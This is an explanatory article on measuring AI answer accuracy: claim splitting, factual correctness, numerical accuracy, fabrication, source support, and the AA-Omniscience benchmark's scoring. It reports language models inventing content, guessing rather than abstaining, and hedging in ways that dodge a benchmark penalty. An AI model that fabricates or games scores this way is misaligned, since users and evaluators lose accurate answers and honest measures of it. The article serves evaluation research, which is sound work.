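# Measuring the accuracy of AI-generated answers: correctness, numbers, fabrication and support from sources

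## The four measures and how an answer is scored on each

AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to generate more of it, answer factual questions in ordinary prose. An answer often contains a dozen or more separate statements, some of them figures, with links to documents that should support them. These statements can fail in largely unrelated ways. A statement may be true but missing from the linked page, or it may match the page exactly when the page is wrong. It may also be right in substance but give the wrong number. Some statements describe invented studies, quotations or events.

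Each answer is scored on four measures that distinguish different kinds of failure. Three of them are based on claims, where a claim is a single statement that a checker can test on its own. Factual correctness is the share of claims that are true according to the best available record. Numerical accuracy is the share of figures that match the record. Fabrication is the share of claims that contain invented content, such as a reference or an event with no basis in any record. A misreported fact is an error but not a fabrication. Evidential support is the share of claims that the cited passage supports, whether or not they are true.

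Studies use the better-known word "hallucination" for different kinds of error. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses it for text that is not faithful to its source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, reports a "response-level hallucination rate" that counts responses with any factual error. An answer that faithfully copies an outdated page is therefore a hallucination by OpenAI's definition but not by that of Rashkin and colleagues.

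Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the annual report of a port inspection agency. The answer contains ten claims, each with a link to a page, and four of the claims are figures.

| Claim | Content | Figure? | True? | Does the cited page bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency inspects commercial ports | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A new director took office during the year | No | Yes | Yes |
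| 3 | The agency opened an office in the north | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | It carried out 1,260 inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | It spent 48 million euros | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | It moved its training school to the coast | No | Yes | No: the page does not contain this |
| 7 | The legal department ran the safety programme | No | No: a later correction names the technical department | Yes |
| 8 | The agency employed 572 people | Yes | No: it employed 527 | No: the page has 527 |
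| 9 | Inspections rose 20 percent on the previous year | Yes | No: they rose 5 percent | No |
| 10 | An independent evaluation praised the safety programme | No | No: no such evaluation exists | No |

### From an answer to a list of judgments

Scoring begins by splitting the answer into claims, because a whole answer, or even a whole sentence, is usually too mixed to call true or false. The practice owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scored short biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. It split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Human annotators did the splitting, starting from a language model's draft. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not.

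Newer procedures leave all the splitting to a model. *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factuality, instructs the model to read the user's question for context, keep only objective statements that someone could in theory check, and break these into atomic facts. Any "not" stays inside its fact so that a denial does not turn into an assertion. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which a model replaces pronouns and incomplete names with full names, because a checker who sees only "It spent 48 million euros" cannot tell what "it" refers to.

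*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests of how well an answer has been split into claims. Each claim should follow from the answer (entailment), the claims together should capture everything checkable in it (coverage), and each should keep the context that affects whether it is true (decontextualization). The paper's extraction method, Claimify, also identifies sentences that have two plausible readings even in context. Of the claims it extracted, 99 percent followed from the source text.

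Manual checks of other splitters have also had good results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports a similar check of 120 text segments. Eleven of them (9 percent) had problems, five of which were slight shifts in meaning. Correcting the poor splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 segments. The samples are small and the developers checked them themselves, but the results suggest that a modern splitter rarely distorts an answer badly.

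Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder, because the number of claims is the denominator of nearly every score. Suppose a splitter breaks claim 1 into the claims that the agency exists, that it carries out inspections, and that it inspects commercial ports. All three are true, so factual correctness rises from 6/10 to 8/12 even though the answer hasn't changed. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies split answers in much the same way.

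The scorer next chooses the record that will count as true. Min and colleagues explicitly defined truth relative to a knowledge source that users consider reliable. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the facts are mostly undisputed and the source is mostly consistent. In our example, claim 7 is true and correctness is 7/10 if the record is the agency's report as first published, but claim 7 is false if the record includes the later correction. A careful scorer therefore writes down which documents make up the record and on what date.

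A record can also leave out true facts. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that their annotators had marked as not supported and found that three were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own Wikipedia page. One was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which is stated on the newspaper's page but not on his. In another case, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

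The scorer next needs the specific page or paragraph cited, because a link to a long report doesn't show which part is meant to support the claim. The framework of Rashkin and colleagues requires a system to supply the relevant parts of its source with each statement, so a claim with no citation fails from the start.

The scorer judges each claim twice, once against the record and once against the passage. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge every example, and hid the source until they had said whether they could understand the output on its own. Readers who see the source first tend to use it to make sense of an unclear statement, and then approve their own interpretation. Many recent studies instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, but judge models also make errors. A judge also needs a rule for claims that the evidence does not settle. Carnerero-Cano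 and colleagues estimate the probability that each claim is true and label it true above 0.5, false below 0.5 and unverified at exactly 0.5. The published definition should include whether unverified claims stay in the denominator, because dropping them raises the score.

### Four fractions

What remains is counting. Factual correctness uses only the judgments against the record:

$$\text{factual correctness} = \frac{\text{claims that are true according to the record}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{6}{10}$$

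Claims 1 to 6 pass. The poor citation of claim 6 makes no difference here, and neither does the good citation of claim 7.

Numerical accuracy has a smaller denominator:

$$\text{numerical accuracy} = \frac{\text{figures that match the record}}{\text{all figures}} = \frac{2}{4}$$

A figure matches when its value, unit, sign, period and definition all agree with the record, within a tolerance that the scorer states in advance. Claim 8 fails on its value because it gives 527 as 572. Claim 9 fails on its period. The agency carried out 1,260 inspections in the year of the report, 1,200 the year before and 1,050 the year before that. Growth over two years was 20 percent, so the arithmetic is right but the words "on the previous year" are wrong. A program that only checked whether 20 appeared in a list of valid growth rates would miss this error.

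For fabrication, unlike the other three, a lower score is better:

$$\text{fabrication} = \frac{\text{claims with content that has no basis in any record}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

Only claim 10 counts as a fabrication, because nobody ever carried out the evaluation it mentions. The answer misreports the staff numbers and the growth in inspections, but those are real quantities. Fabrication takes the most work to judge of the four measures, because a claim that is missing from its cited page may still be true, as claim 6 is. The scorer has to search wherever an evaluation of the agency would have been recorded or mentioned.

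Evidential support uses only the judgments against the cited passages:

$$\text{evidential support} = \frac{\text{claims that the cited passage bears out}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{6}{10}$$

The usual definition of this judgment comes from Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* in the context of the conversation and at the time it was made. The passage need not use the same words. In one of their examples, the passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A reader can add the numbers, though readers may differ on how much calculation and background knowledge to allow. By the same reasoning, a claim of 5 percent growth would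 pass if the cited page gave totals for both years that showed a 5 percent increase.

A cited passage must support the claim, not just cover the same topic. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) complain in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* that researchers routinely conflate topical match with support by the cited evidence. If the page cited for claim 6 is about the training school's courses, it will score well on topical match even though it contains nothing about a move to the coast.

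### Why equal scores can hide different claims

In the example, correctness and support are both 6/10, but not for the same claims. Claims 1 to 6 are true, while claims 1 to 5 and claim 7 have support, so only five of the ten claims pass both tests. That number can't be worked out from the two scores, which would be the same if anywhere from two to six claims passed both. To report how much of an answer is both true and supported, researchers have to count those claims directly.

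The separation goes back to Rashkin and colleagues, who chose to avoid absolute judgments of factuality and left the quality of the source to other measures. FActScore measures factual correctness, although its use of the word "supported" obscures this. Min and colleagues called a fact "supported" when Wikipedia confirmed it, regardless of what the system had cited. They also looked briefly at citations. For PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, 36.0 percent of supported sentences carried a citation, against 37.6 percent of unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation gave a reader in 2023 practically no information about whether the sentence was true.

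More recently, *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that a system can retrieve more relevant evidence than another and still give less correct answers. It tested systems that gather passages from the works of five Chinese prose writers and then answer questions about them. Among the systems that gathered their own evidence, HippoRAG2 gave the most correct answers, scoring 69.1 out of 100, although only 2.1 percent of the material it gathered directly supported the points required in the answers. Mem0 had the highest share of directly supporting material, 20.2 percent, but the lowest score for correctness, 52.8. These percentages are not rates of evidential support, because the study graded everything a system retrieved rather than the passage cited for each claim.

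The other measures overlap with these two. A wrong figure is also a factual error, so claims 8 and 9 lower both correctness and numerical accuracy. A fabricated claim is normally false and unsupported as well, so claim 10 counts against three measures. The total is eleven faults (four false claims, four unsupported claims, two wrong figures and one fabrication), although only five claims have anything wrong with them.

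Averaging the four scores is no better. If fabrication is scored as the share of claims that are not fabricated, the scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.65. An answer with no fabrication but one fewer supported claim would have the same mean, though most readers would not consider an invented evaluation equivalent to a missing citation.

The alternative is to sort claims into mutually exclusive error types. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a judge model gives each claim exactly one of four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. For the agency example, a scorer might count five sound claims, one true claim with a bad citation, one claim copied faithfully from an outdated page, two wrong figures and one fabrication. The counts add up to ten, which makes them convenient for charts and for dividing up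 the work of fixing errors.

Assigning each claim only one type requires a rule for which type takes precedence when several fit, and discards the others. In the four-label scheme, the judge model receives both the retrieved evidence and a reference answer, which is the answer fixed in advance as correct. When the two conflict, as they do for claim 7, a single label has to cover both. It seems better to record the separate judgments for every claim and derive exclusive types from them when a chart needs them, because the separate judgments can't be recovered from a single type.

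### Claims or answers as the unit

All the scores so far are claim-level rates, which give the share of claims with a certain fault. An answer-level rate gives the share of answers that contain at least one such claim, and it can be very much higher. If a share *p* of claims is fabricated and an answer has *n* independent claims, then

$$\text{share of answers with at least one fabrication} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

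With *p* at 1 percent and 20 claims per answer, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The same system can therefore have a rate of one in a hundred when counted by claim and almost one in five when counted by answer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones, probably in part because one error led to the next. Clustering lowers the answer-level rate. In the extreme case, where one answer in a hundred is entirely invented and the rest contain no fabrications, the rate is 1 percent. If no answer has more than one fabrication, it is 20 percent. The formula is useful for estimating the size of the problem, but finding the actual answer-level rate requires counting the answers that contain a fabrication.

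In OpenAI's reports, accuracy improved more per claim than per response. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its responses were 18 percent less likely to contain any error. The gap was wider in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), where claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

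For example, if the share of false claims falls from 5 to 4 percent while answers grow from 20 claims to 25, the individual claims have become more accurate. But if errors are independent of one another, the share of answers with at least one error barely falls, from 64.2 to 64.0 percent.

In these measurements, a company tested its own products on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so the results do not describe ordinary use. "Less likely to be false" also does not mean the same as "more likely to be correct". If 10 percent of claims are false, cutting that share by a third makes a claim less than 4 percent more likely to be correct.

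Whether errors are counted per claim or per response can change which model ranks higher. In a chart of older models in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 has a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7 against 12.9 percent) but a larger share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0 against 20.6 percent). o3 also gives more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). The gaps are small, and the response-level figures count only major errors, so part of the reversal may reflect how severe the errors are rather than how long the responses are.

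Rashkin and colleagues judged each output as a whole and failed it if any span was unsupported. Min and colleagues objected that this rule gives zero both to a biography with two-thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. The agency summary would also get zero, despite its six supported claims. Whether it is better to score whole answers or single claims depends on the use. Someone who pastes the entire summary into a briefing needs to know how often an answer contains any error, while someone who looks up the agency's budget needs to know how likely that one claim is to be wrong.

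### What the four measures leave out

The largest gap in the four measures is omission. They all start from what an answer contains, so an assistant can improve its scores by writing less. Min and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own score, using the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Its facts were largely right, but it said she was excluded from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and eventually became queen.

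The usual remedy is a measure of recall, the share of the facts that an answer should contain which it does contain. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists tools from outside developers without endorsing them, gives the standard procedure. The scorer splits both the answer and a reference text into claims, and counts the answer's claims that the reference bears out (TP), those that it does not (FP) and the reference claims missing from the answer (FN). Then

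$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a full summary of the agency's report needed twelve facts and the answer's six true claims were among them, precision would be 0.6, recall 0.5 and F₁ about 0.55.

There is often no agreed list of what an answer should contain. As a substitute for standard recall, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by a target number *K*, the median number of claims, and cap the result at 1. This penalises very short answers but does not test whether the right facts are present, so six trivial facts about the agency would score the same as six important ones.

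The four measures also leave out relevance, and FActScore shows how irrelevant facts can affect a score meant to measure truth. Its annotators had a separate label for facts unrelated to the request, and they applied it to 14.8 percent of PerplexityAI's results, often because the system had copied irrelevant search results. The published shares imply that these facts stayed in the denominator and so lowered the score as much as false ones did. PerplexityAI scored 71.5 percent; without the irrelevant facts it would have scored about 85 percent. Either figure is defensible, but only the second is close to the share of relevant facts that were right.

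The fractions also leave out questions that a system declines to answer; FActScore, for instance, averages only over the responses a model gives. Every claim has the same weight, an assumption that Min and colleagues stated. The invented evaluation in claim 10 and the transposed staff number in claim 8 therefore each lower factual correctness by one tenth. But if the user wanted the summary in order to decide whether to renew the safety programme, the invented evaluation could settle the decision, while the wrong staff number would probably not affect it.

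## Factual correctness: tests against reference answers

The simplest way to measure factual correctness is to ask questions that already have reference answers. A grader then only has to compare two short texts, instead of splitting an answer into claims and looking for evidence on each one. Unlike the four measures, such a test can also account for abstention, when a system declines to answer or says that it does not know.

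Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one of the largest of these tests. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities, the social sciences, the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The models answer from memory, without web search or other tools.

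Most commercial assistants can search the web, so a score on AA-Omniscience does not estimate how often they are right. Artificial Analysis tests memory anyway, on the grounds that a model needs some knowledge to search well. The article that launched the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a query about "MCP". A model that does not recognise the abbreviation for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and read the wrong pages.

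### Building the questions and grading the answers

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. Each question had to have one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and make sense to an expert who had never seen the source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. GPT-5 removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because answering it depends on having seen one particular page.

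Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The scores therefore compare models on hard material and are a poor guide to error rates in daily use. A model that gets 39 percent right on AA-Omniscience does not get 61 percent of people's ordinary questions wrong. The paper acknowledges two other limits: all the questions are in English, many of them from American and British sources, and GPT-5's wording may suit models of its own family.

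Before each question, the model is instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then assigns the response one of four grades. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did, although the paper gives no figure for the agreement. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

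The boundaries between the grades are less clear than this example suggests. Under the grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when it is 28 million, because it adds detail. A height of 1.75 metres is accepted when the reference answer is 1.73, even though the same instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure. The answer "1.5" is incorrect for a software version numbered 1.5.0. These choices affect the results, because the test's headline score deducts a full point for an incorrect answer and nothing for a partly correct one.

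A model can also avoid the penalty by hedging. In one of the instructions' examples, a model says it does not know who proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, then adds that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is correct. This answer is graded "not attempted". Such cases may be rare, but they favour models that tend to hedge this way over models that name one person and get it wrong.

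### Three scores from the same four counts

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct, *i* the incorrect and *a* the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from them:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Each answer is judged as a whole, and abstentions count as failures. For the index, a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer scores −1, and any other response scores 0. The index runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means there were as many wrong answers as right ones.

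The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. **It is not the share of all answers that are wrong**, because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. "Hallucination" here covers every kind of incorrect answer, from a date that is off by a year to a wholly invented name, so the rate does not measure fabrication.

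Three imaginary systems that each answer 100 questions show how far apart the scores can be:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 87.5% | 25 |
| B | 92 | 7 | 1 | 92% | 87.5% | 85 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 65 | 30% | 7.1% | 25 |

Systems A and B have the same hallucination rate, although A gives five times as many wrong answers. B answers far more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the correct answer, it guesses as often as A does. A and C have the same index score, although A attempts nearly every question and is wrong about a third of the time, while C declines two questions in three and rarely makes a mistake.

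Anyone who has the accuracy and the hallucination rate can work out how many of all the answers are wrong:

$$\text{share of all answers that are wrong} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

For system A this is 0.875 × 0.40, or 35 percent. Published articles do confuse the two rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gave a rate of 88 percent beside an accuracy of 54 percent. Those cannot both be shares of all answers, since they add up to 142 percent. The 88 percent is a share of the answers that were not correct, so about 40 percent of all answers were wrong.

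Someone who already has an answer from one of these systems needs a different measure, the share of attempted answers that are correct, which is 63 percent for A and 86 percent for C. Earlier tests used this measure, but it also has a weakness, because a system can score 100 percent by answering one question correctly and declining the other 99.

### Results at launch and on the current board

Artificial Analysis published the first results in November 2025. They are now out of date, but they show that the scores can rank real systems differently. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 percent respectively. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8.

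In the table below, the shares of wrong answers and the figures that begin with "about" are calculated from the published scores. The last two rows come from a later, different set of questions, so they do not measure progress since the launch.

| Model | Edition | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | All answers that are wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
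| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, November 2026 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, and Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. Its rate was low because it declined most questions. When it did answer, it was right about two times in five. That is no better than GPT-5, so users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

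The current edition, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. It also fixed questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, so the automated process had let some faulty questions through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, and the company calls the index the "net score". Scores on the two editions are not directly comparable.

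On 1 November 2026, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 68 percent. Its net score of 46 means that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 69 percent, or between 65 and 73 percent allowing for rounding. A reader who mistook this for the error rate would think the model was wrong about three times as often as it was.

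Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. By the same arithmetic, it gave about nine fewer correct answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1, but about 17 fewer wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. With 3,000 questions, scores of this size have a sampling margin of error of about three points either way, so they don't reliably rank the two Claude models.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same board, at 4 percent, but was not among the top three on net score. On an earlier board from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model that knows very little can still reach a rate that low by refusing nearly every question it would get wrong.

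### Why scoring only correct answers rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models helps keep them overconfident. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Developers want high scores, so the training that follows a model's initial learning from text reinforces the habit of always answering. Jackson and colleagues built their index on this argument.

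If a test counts only correct answers, a model with probability *q* of being right scores *q* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so answering gives the higher expected score however small *q* is. For example, on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses blindly on 40 questions will gain about ten points, and the roughly 30 wrong answers will not lower its score.

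Now suppose that a wrong answer costs λ points. The average gain from an attempt becomes

$$q - \lambda(1-q)$$

which is above zero only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. A penalty of half a point would lower this threshold to one third, and a penalty of nine points would raise it to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the required confidence in the question, so that a model can adjust its behaviour to the penalty.

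The incentive to guess is hard to dispute, but how much of the observed guessing it explains is much less certain. AA-Omniscience cannot settle this, since it compares finished models that differ in size, data and training. Some of its results fit the argument. Every model was told that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer, yet GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. A habit acquired in training could explain this. But Anthropic's models faced the same public benchmarks, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26 percent, so developers can evidently resist whatever pressure the benchmarks exert. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, changing only the penalty for wrong answers.

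A penalty for wrong answers also works only if a model can already distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, since the penalty doesn't provide that ability. If a system is right 40 percent of the time and equally unsure of every answer, and each error subtracts one point, it scores best by answering nothing, which makes it useless.

Penalizing wrong answers is not appropriate for every task. Artificial Analysis argues for the penalty only for factual knowledge, and accepts that in work such as programming an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone asking for the date of a court ruling usually has no such quick check.

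### One combined score or several

The best argument for a combined score is that people have to choose between systems, and a single number that counts errors ranks them more sensibly than accuracy does. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were level on accuracy at launch, although GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. On another early leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 guessed heavily and ranked first on accuracy with 57 percent, but it scored only 20 on the index, so about 37 percent of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index with 33.

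A combined score also makes the crudest tricks less effective. A model that answers everything loses points for its wrong answers, and one that declines all 6,000 questions scores 0 on the index. At launch, though, a score of 0 would have placed fourth out of 36, as Jackson and colleagues point out. In practice, every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. The paper suggests that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, putting it ahead of one that refused everything.

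Any choice of penalty assumes that an error is equally serious for every user. Systems A and C tie at 25 only because a wrong answer loses one point and a right answer earns one. If a wrong answer loses half a point, A scores 42.5 and C scores 27.5. If it loses three points, A scores −45 and C scores 15. A student looking for leads to check might reasonably prefer A, while a pharmacist with no time to check would want C. A more accurate test would not resolve this difference, because it comes from how serious an error is for each of them.

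Combined scores can also hide an increase in guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the original question set, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2 percent against 65.4), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 percent against 63.6). In every hundred questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the index did not change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent.

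Averaging over subjects has a similar effect. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that picked the overall leader would therefore not have chosen the model with the best health score. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in the science group.

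Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, scores accuracy and hallucination rate separately instead of using the net score. Accuracy gets 10 percent of the total weight, and one minus the hallucination rate gets 5 percent. In June 2026 the weights were 8 and 4 percent, the same two-to-one ratio, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Under the current weights, system A would earn 6.6 of the 15 available points and system C would earn 7.6, although the two tied on the net score.

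Under this formula, an extra correct answer can lower a model's score. A model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, which is close to the profile of Claude Fable 5.1, scores 8.36 points. If it correctly answers one of those ten remaining questions, its accuracy rises, but the number of questions it did not get right falls from 32 to 31. The same 22 errors are then a larger share of that total, so the hallucination rate rises from 68.8 to 71.0 percent and the score falls to 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a measure of factual correctness should not fall at all when a model gets another question right. It falls because the formula treats the hallucination rate as a separate quality to add to accuracy, even though the rate's denominator changes with accuracy.

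The company applies a stricter rule in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work. A task gets no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This rule suits filings that a lawyer would have to withdraw over one false statement. But a document with one material hallucination gets the same zero as a document with twenty, so the score is a poor guide to how much correction a draft needs.

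Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite averages the scores from four tests: answering from memory, answering with web search, staying faithful to a supplied document and answering questions about images. The four scores are also available separately, which matters because the tasks call for different abilities. A high average that comes largely from web search is of little use to a team that wants summaries of its own contracts.

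It therefore seems best to publish a combined score only together with the four counts behind it, because readers can't recover the counts from the index. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, they can calculate the index themselves or replace its penalty with one that suits their own use.

### Precision and recall in long answers

Reference answers work well when the right response is a name or a number. Long answers have to be checked with the claim-by-claim method, which usually doesn't show where a system abstained. A system that does not know when two companies merged can write a page about them without mentioning the date. Leaving out a doubtful claim raises precision, and only a measure of recall detects the omission.

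Carnerero-Cano and colleagues combine precision with their capped recall, which depends on the target number *K*, using the usual F₁ formula. The resulting score, F₁@K, comes from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. As in FActScore, a claim counts as supported when an outside source confirms it, regardless of what the answer cited.

The choice of *K* can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose that a short answer has 12 claims, 11 of them supported, and a long one has 30 claims, 21 of them supported. With *K* at 20, the short answer scores 0.69 and the long one 0.82. With *K* at 10, the long answer still scores 0.82 but the short one rises to 0.96. The long answer has ten more supported claims but also eight more unsupported ones, and the researcher's choice of *K* determines which difference counts for more. The median that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use as *K* also depends on how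 long the answers in a collection are. F₁@K therefore has the same weakness as the net score, because the trade-off between saying more and being right is hidden in a parameter.

Deletion can also inflate precision when a program edits the answers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built a system that corrects long answers. It checks each claim against search results, has a language model rewrite the false and unverified ones, and keeps the new version only if precision has risen. In their example, an answer has two true claims, two false ones and one that the evidence does not settle. Rewriting corrects or removes the faulty claims and raises precision from 0.42 to 0.93.

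Part of that gain comes from dropping the unsettled claim, which may have been true. A rule based only on precision would also accept a rewrite that cut every statement too obscure for a search engine to confirm. This is presumably why the researchers also report recall and a separate measure of comprehensiveness.

Precision also makes the penalty for an error depend on the length of the answer. One false claim added to ten true ones lowers precision from 1 to 0.91, but added to a hundred true ones, it lowers precision only to 0.99. A long report can therefore contain several serious errors and still have higher precision than a short note with one, although the person who acts on the report has more false statements to find. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, applies the same penalty to every wrong answer.

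## Numerical accuracy: tests on official statistics and company accounts

Measures of factual correctness treat a wrong figure like any other false claim. Figures also need a separate measure because wrong ones are harder for readers to notice than most false claims, and easier for a program to check. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reports the Philippine economy's growth in 2024 as 6 percent, when World Bank data put it at 5.7 percent. Nothing in the assistant's sentence would alert a reader to the error.

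Asking a model the same question again does not reliably show whether its answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models questions about company filings and had each model answer again eight times. When all eight new answers agreed with the first, 15 to 23 percent of the answers were still wrong, depending on the model.

Further training on financial material can make a model invent more figures. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared summaries of 240 financial texts by three versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. The original version put an invented sum of money into 5.4 percent of its summaries. The rate was 82.5 percent after further training on financial prose, and 90.8 percent after additional training on financial questions and calculations (the paper's abstract gives 98 percent). Some amounts, such as 3.3 billion dollars,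 appeared repeatedly in summaries of unrelated documents.

A program can compare two numbers, such as 6 and 5.7, without a judge model. But someone must first decide which figure to treat as correct and how close an answer must be to it. The results below depend heavily on both decisions.

### Kinds of numerical error

The table shows how a figure can fail to match the record, using the port inspection agency from the first section and a few more invented details.

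| Error | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cell | The legal department spent 6 million euros and the technical department 9 million | The technical department spent 6 million euros |
| Unit or scale | The agency spent 48 million euros | It spent 48 billion euros |
| Sign | Inspections rose 5 percent | Inspections fell 5 percent |
| Period | 1,260 inspections this year, 1,200 last year | 1,200 inspections this year |
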